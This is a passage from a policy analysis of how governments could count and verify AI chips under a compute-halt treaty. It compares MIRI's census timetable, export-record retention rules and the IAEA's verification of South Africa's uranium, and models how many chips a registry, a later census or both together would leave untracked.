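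The deadlines closely match the time the smallest clusters would need, but larger clusters in the same row would finish much sooner. A cluster of 900 chips could reach the limit in 13 days, and the authority might not find it until day 100, by which time its owner could have completed seven forbidden runs.

The timetable also conflicts with the treaty's text, which allows 120 days for all covered clusters, including those the appendix expects to take two years. Two years is more believable. The MIRI researchers say clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

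Even this schedule assumes that governments have already been tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, have prepared buildings to receive chips, and have trained staff. A fast census would therefore also depend on an early start.

### How inspectors would check the declarations

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method in which each country declares its AI data centers and the number of chips in each. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the chips. If owners could move chips between visits, the inspectors add cameras and controls at the exits. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites through informants, electricity data and hacking.

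Sampling can expose a false declaration about a known building, but finding an unknown building is harder. Scher and Thiergart think a country could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, because AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. If methods for training across several sites keep improving, 20 such clusters could do the work of one with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest searching for data centers might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered. The MIRI researchers are more optimistic and think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000.

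For smaller sites, sales records may therefore be the best evidence. If a chipmaker's files show 5,000 chips going to a company that has declared none, inspectors know whom to question even if they have never seen the building. The draft treaty would collect several years of records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers, on the expectation that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

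A government would have to change both the buyer's and the seller's records to falsify this evidence. China can't alter Nvidia's files, but the US government has influence over both Nvidia and its largest customers. China would therefore probably want independent figures from factories in Taiwan or memory makers in South Korea.

Like a software update, a hardware recall could strengthen the authority's control over chips it had found, but it wouldn't help it find many more. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a suitable add-on processor, and another year to make enough of them and fit them to existing chips. Technicians would need physical access to every chip. The MIRI researchers expect retrofitting to take one to two years, but only if the authority is already tracking the chips.

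Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing AI chips, and suggested that governments closely follow the resale of H100s throughout 2025.

### Five years of paperwork for chips that last up to ten

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Period of retention* requires companies to keep their export records for five years. The five years start from the latest of the export, any later transfer or diversion the company knows about, and the end of the transaction. Another rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, sets the same period for shipping documents. The Census Bureau keeps its own copies of electronic export filings, so some trace of a shipment may last longer.

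If chips last five to ten years, the duty to keep export records ends at about the age when chips start to retire, and the average chip would run for another two and a half years. A company that exported an H100 in January 2023 could destroy the records in January 2028, though the chip might still be working in 2032.

The next table estimates how much working computing power will be more than five years old when a census takes place. It uses the sales record since 2022, assumes that sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, and spreads retirements evenly between ages five and ten. The last column assumes that 24% of the chips fell under US export rules.

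| Census at the end of | Working chips over five years old (millions of H100-equivalents) | Of these, under US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2029 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 2030 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 2031 | 42 | 10 |

Many companies will keep their records longer than required, and a legal resale abroad can restart the five-year period. A secret diversion doesn't, because the exporter doesn't know about it. The exporter may therefore discard its records of diverted chips sooner than those of legally resold ones, even though a census would need the records of diverted chips most.

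The U.S. government may soon have more time to prosecute export-control violations. According to Torres Trade Law, a Commerce Department official urged Congress in February 2026 to extend the time limit for these cases from five years to ten. A Senate bill from that August, *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), would do so. A longer limit would give honest exporters a reason to hold on to proof that they had followed the rules, though it would not itself require them to keep records.

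The government can also keep records from being destroyed without a new law. Once BIS or any other agency asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without written permission, no matter how old it is. The rule refers to "a certain record or records", so a company might challenge a request for everything it has. Officials could still ask the few large chipmakers and server manufacturers for records of their AI chip sales. Purely domestic sales would need a separate rule.

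Even a perfect sales record identifies only the buyer, who may no longer have the chip or may have been a front from the start. The servers in the Supermicro case went through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, according to BIS. The exporter's files could lead investigators to an intermediary, but the investigators would need other evidence to trace the servers from there. Similarly, when a cloud company goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the chips in many small lots, and a few years later there may be nobody left who knows where they went.

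If the large cloud companies keep their servers for five or six years, as they plan to, chips they bought in 2024 and 2025 will start to reach the second-hand market in large numbers between 2029 and 2031. In the same years, exporters will become free to destroy their records of chips of that age. A census of today's chips should be fairly easy until about 2029 and harder every year after that.

This affects only a small part of the stock while the boom lasts, because growth of 2.5 times a year keeps chips over five years old to about 1% of the total. If sales stayed level for long enough, chips that old would make up a third of the working stock. A late census, like a late registry, would therefore be much less effective after the boom.

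### South Africa's uranium

South Africa's nuclear program is an example of a late count. The country secretly built six nuclear bombs, stopped in 1989, took them apart, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had to check that nothing was missing. The country's main source of bomb material, the Pilot Enrichment Plant, had closed in 1990, and workers had partly dismantled it.

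An enrichment plant separates uranium into a product with more uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and a waste with less. The process doesn't destroy any uranium-235, so the amounts going in and coming out should balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If the right-hand side is too small, some of the product may be missing. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains how the inspectors calculated this balance from the plant's accounts. They then compared the accounts with daily operating records, including which parts of the plant had been running and how much electricity it had used since 1980. They also measured samples of the uranium. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s and, "fortunately, had not been destroyed".

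The balance showed a discrepancy. The plant's managers had measured the enriched product properly but had no formal program for measuring the waste, because it was worth little. There was a lot of waste, so a small error in measuring it could look like missing bomb material. The inspectors nevertheless reported in September 1992 that they had found no evidence of an incomplete declaration.

Six months later, South Africa's president announced that the country had built the bombs. The earlier finding wasn't necessarily wrong, because the uranium from the bombs was already back in the declared stock. But the inspectors had missed a good deal about the program. In 1992 they had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and described a metal building with a concrete floor, but they didn't mention the site's two shafts for underground nuclear tests. Officials had destroyed most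 of the program's classified documents by the day before the announcement.

By September 1993, the IAEA had made 22 trips to South Africa and carried out more than 150 inspections, according to its report *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Over almost two years, its team had examined many thousands of records from the Pilot Enrichment Plant and, with help from the plant's officials, reduced the discrepancy to the uncertainty expected from such records. A discrepancy at a second enrichment plant remained unexplained, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons program had used.

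An independent estimate shows how much uncertainty could remain. *Highly enriched uranium production for South African nuclear weapons* (Cochran, 1994) put production at the equivalent of 735 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, plus or minus 53 kilograms. The total would be enough for 12 Hiroshima-type bombs at about 61 kilograms each, so the margin of error was nearly enough for another.

Opinions differ on how hard the job was. A participant in the inspections, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023), called accounting for the material complicated but well within the IAEA's ability. Three IAEA safeguards officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), gave more weight to the effort, writing in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* that the work took a great deal of staff time and needed extensive cooperation from South Africa, including access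 to closed plants and old operating records.

Full assurance took much longer. The IAEA's 2010 statement was the first to include South Africa among the states where all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Part of the 19-year wait was for a legal reason, because the IAEA drew this conclusion only for states that had accepted an additional inspection agreement, which it didn't introduce until 1997.

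### How far the comparison carries over to chips

The biggest difference is that uranium doesn't wear out. A bomb's worth of uranium that inspectors missed in 1991 would still be usable today, whereas most chips that a census missed would stop working within ten years. A census of chips can therefore tolerate some errors that a census of uranium can't, at least if the halt lasts through its first decade.

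Chips are also easier to count because they come in whole units with serial numbers, while the IAEA had to estimate how much uranium was stuck inside the plant's equipment. Checking installed chips against a list of serial numbers should take less than two years.

In other ways, South Africa was the easier case. A single state program had made the material at a few sites and never sold it on, whereas AI chips pass through distributors, cloud companies and second-hand dealers worldwide. South Africa had also given up its bombs and wanted people to believe it, so it supplied thousands of records, while a government with a hidden cluster would withhold them.

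Chip inspectors would still depend on old records, as the IAEA did. South Africa's records had survived for up to 15 years, although the agreement required only five, and inspectors couldn't count on the same luck with chips.

### Register now, save the records or count later

The number of chips each option leaves untracked depends on how many a census can find. Suppose a halt begins in January 2029 and sales grow 2.5-fold each year until then. About 340 million H100-equivalents would be working, including 53 million sold before 2027. The table shows how many would remain untracked, in millions of H100-equivalents, at three census success rates. It assumes that a registry opened in January 2027 would miss 1% of new chips.

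| Policy | Census finds 80% | Census finds 90% | Census finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything in 2029, with no registry | 68 | 34 | 3 |
| Register new chips from 2027 and never count the old ones | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Register new chips from 2027 and count the old ones in 2029 | 13 | 8 | 3 |

With only two years of lead time, a registry alone does worse than a late census that finds more than about 84% of all chips. Most chips are in cloud companies' large, visible sites, so a census could well find more than that, and to that extent the objection is right. A government that registered only new chips would miss tens of millions of H100-equivalents that it could have found by asking.

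A longer lead time favors the registry. If the halt began in January 2030 instead and growth continued, a late census that found 90% of chips would miss about 85 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 60 million for the registry alone. This is because the unregistered stock barely grows, while the census misses a tenth of a total stock that has more than doubled.

Combining a registry with a census is better than using either alone, unless the census can find 99% of the chips, which would make it as good as the registry. That seems unlikely for a count held during a halt. Smuggled chips alone were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and their owners won't report them. A registry would have trouble with smuggling too. If it missed 5% of new chips instead of 1%, it would leave out about 11 million more. But with a census that found 90% of the old chips, the two together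 would still miss only about 20 million, compared with 34 million for the census alone.

Saving the sales records would help a later census find more chips, though it wouldn't register any. It is the cheapest option and the least urgent. The law still protects export records for nearly everything sold since the start of 2022, and by the end of 2028 that protection will have lapsed for only about 0.4 million H100-equivalents. Delaying a registry by one year, until January 2028, would leave out another 82 million if sales keep growing at the recent rate. Saved records would still be little help with chips that changed hands without paperwork, chips that owners scrapped without a certificate, or Huawei chips whose sales records China refused to share.

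Owners' incentives are another reason not to wait. A company loses almost nothing by reporting its chips before a halt, but if it reports them once a halt has begun, it could lose the use of hardware worth billions of dollars. The MIRI researchers evidently expect some owners to cheat, because in their timetable staff go to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from smuggling chips out.

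Governments could, however, take the census early. If they counted existing chips in 2027, when they opened a registry for new ones, most of the old chips would still be with their first owners, export records would still exist, and few owners would have a reason to hide anything.
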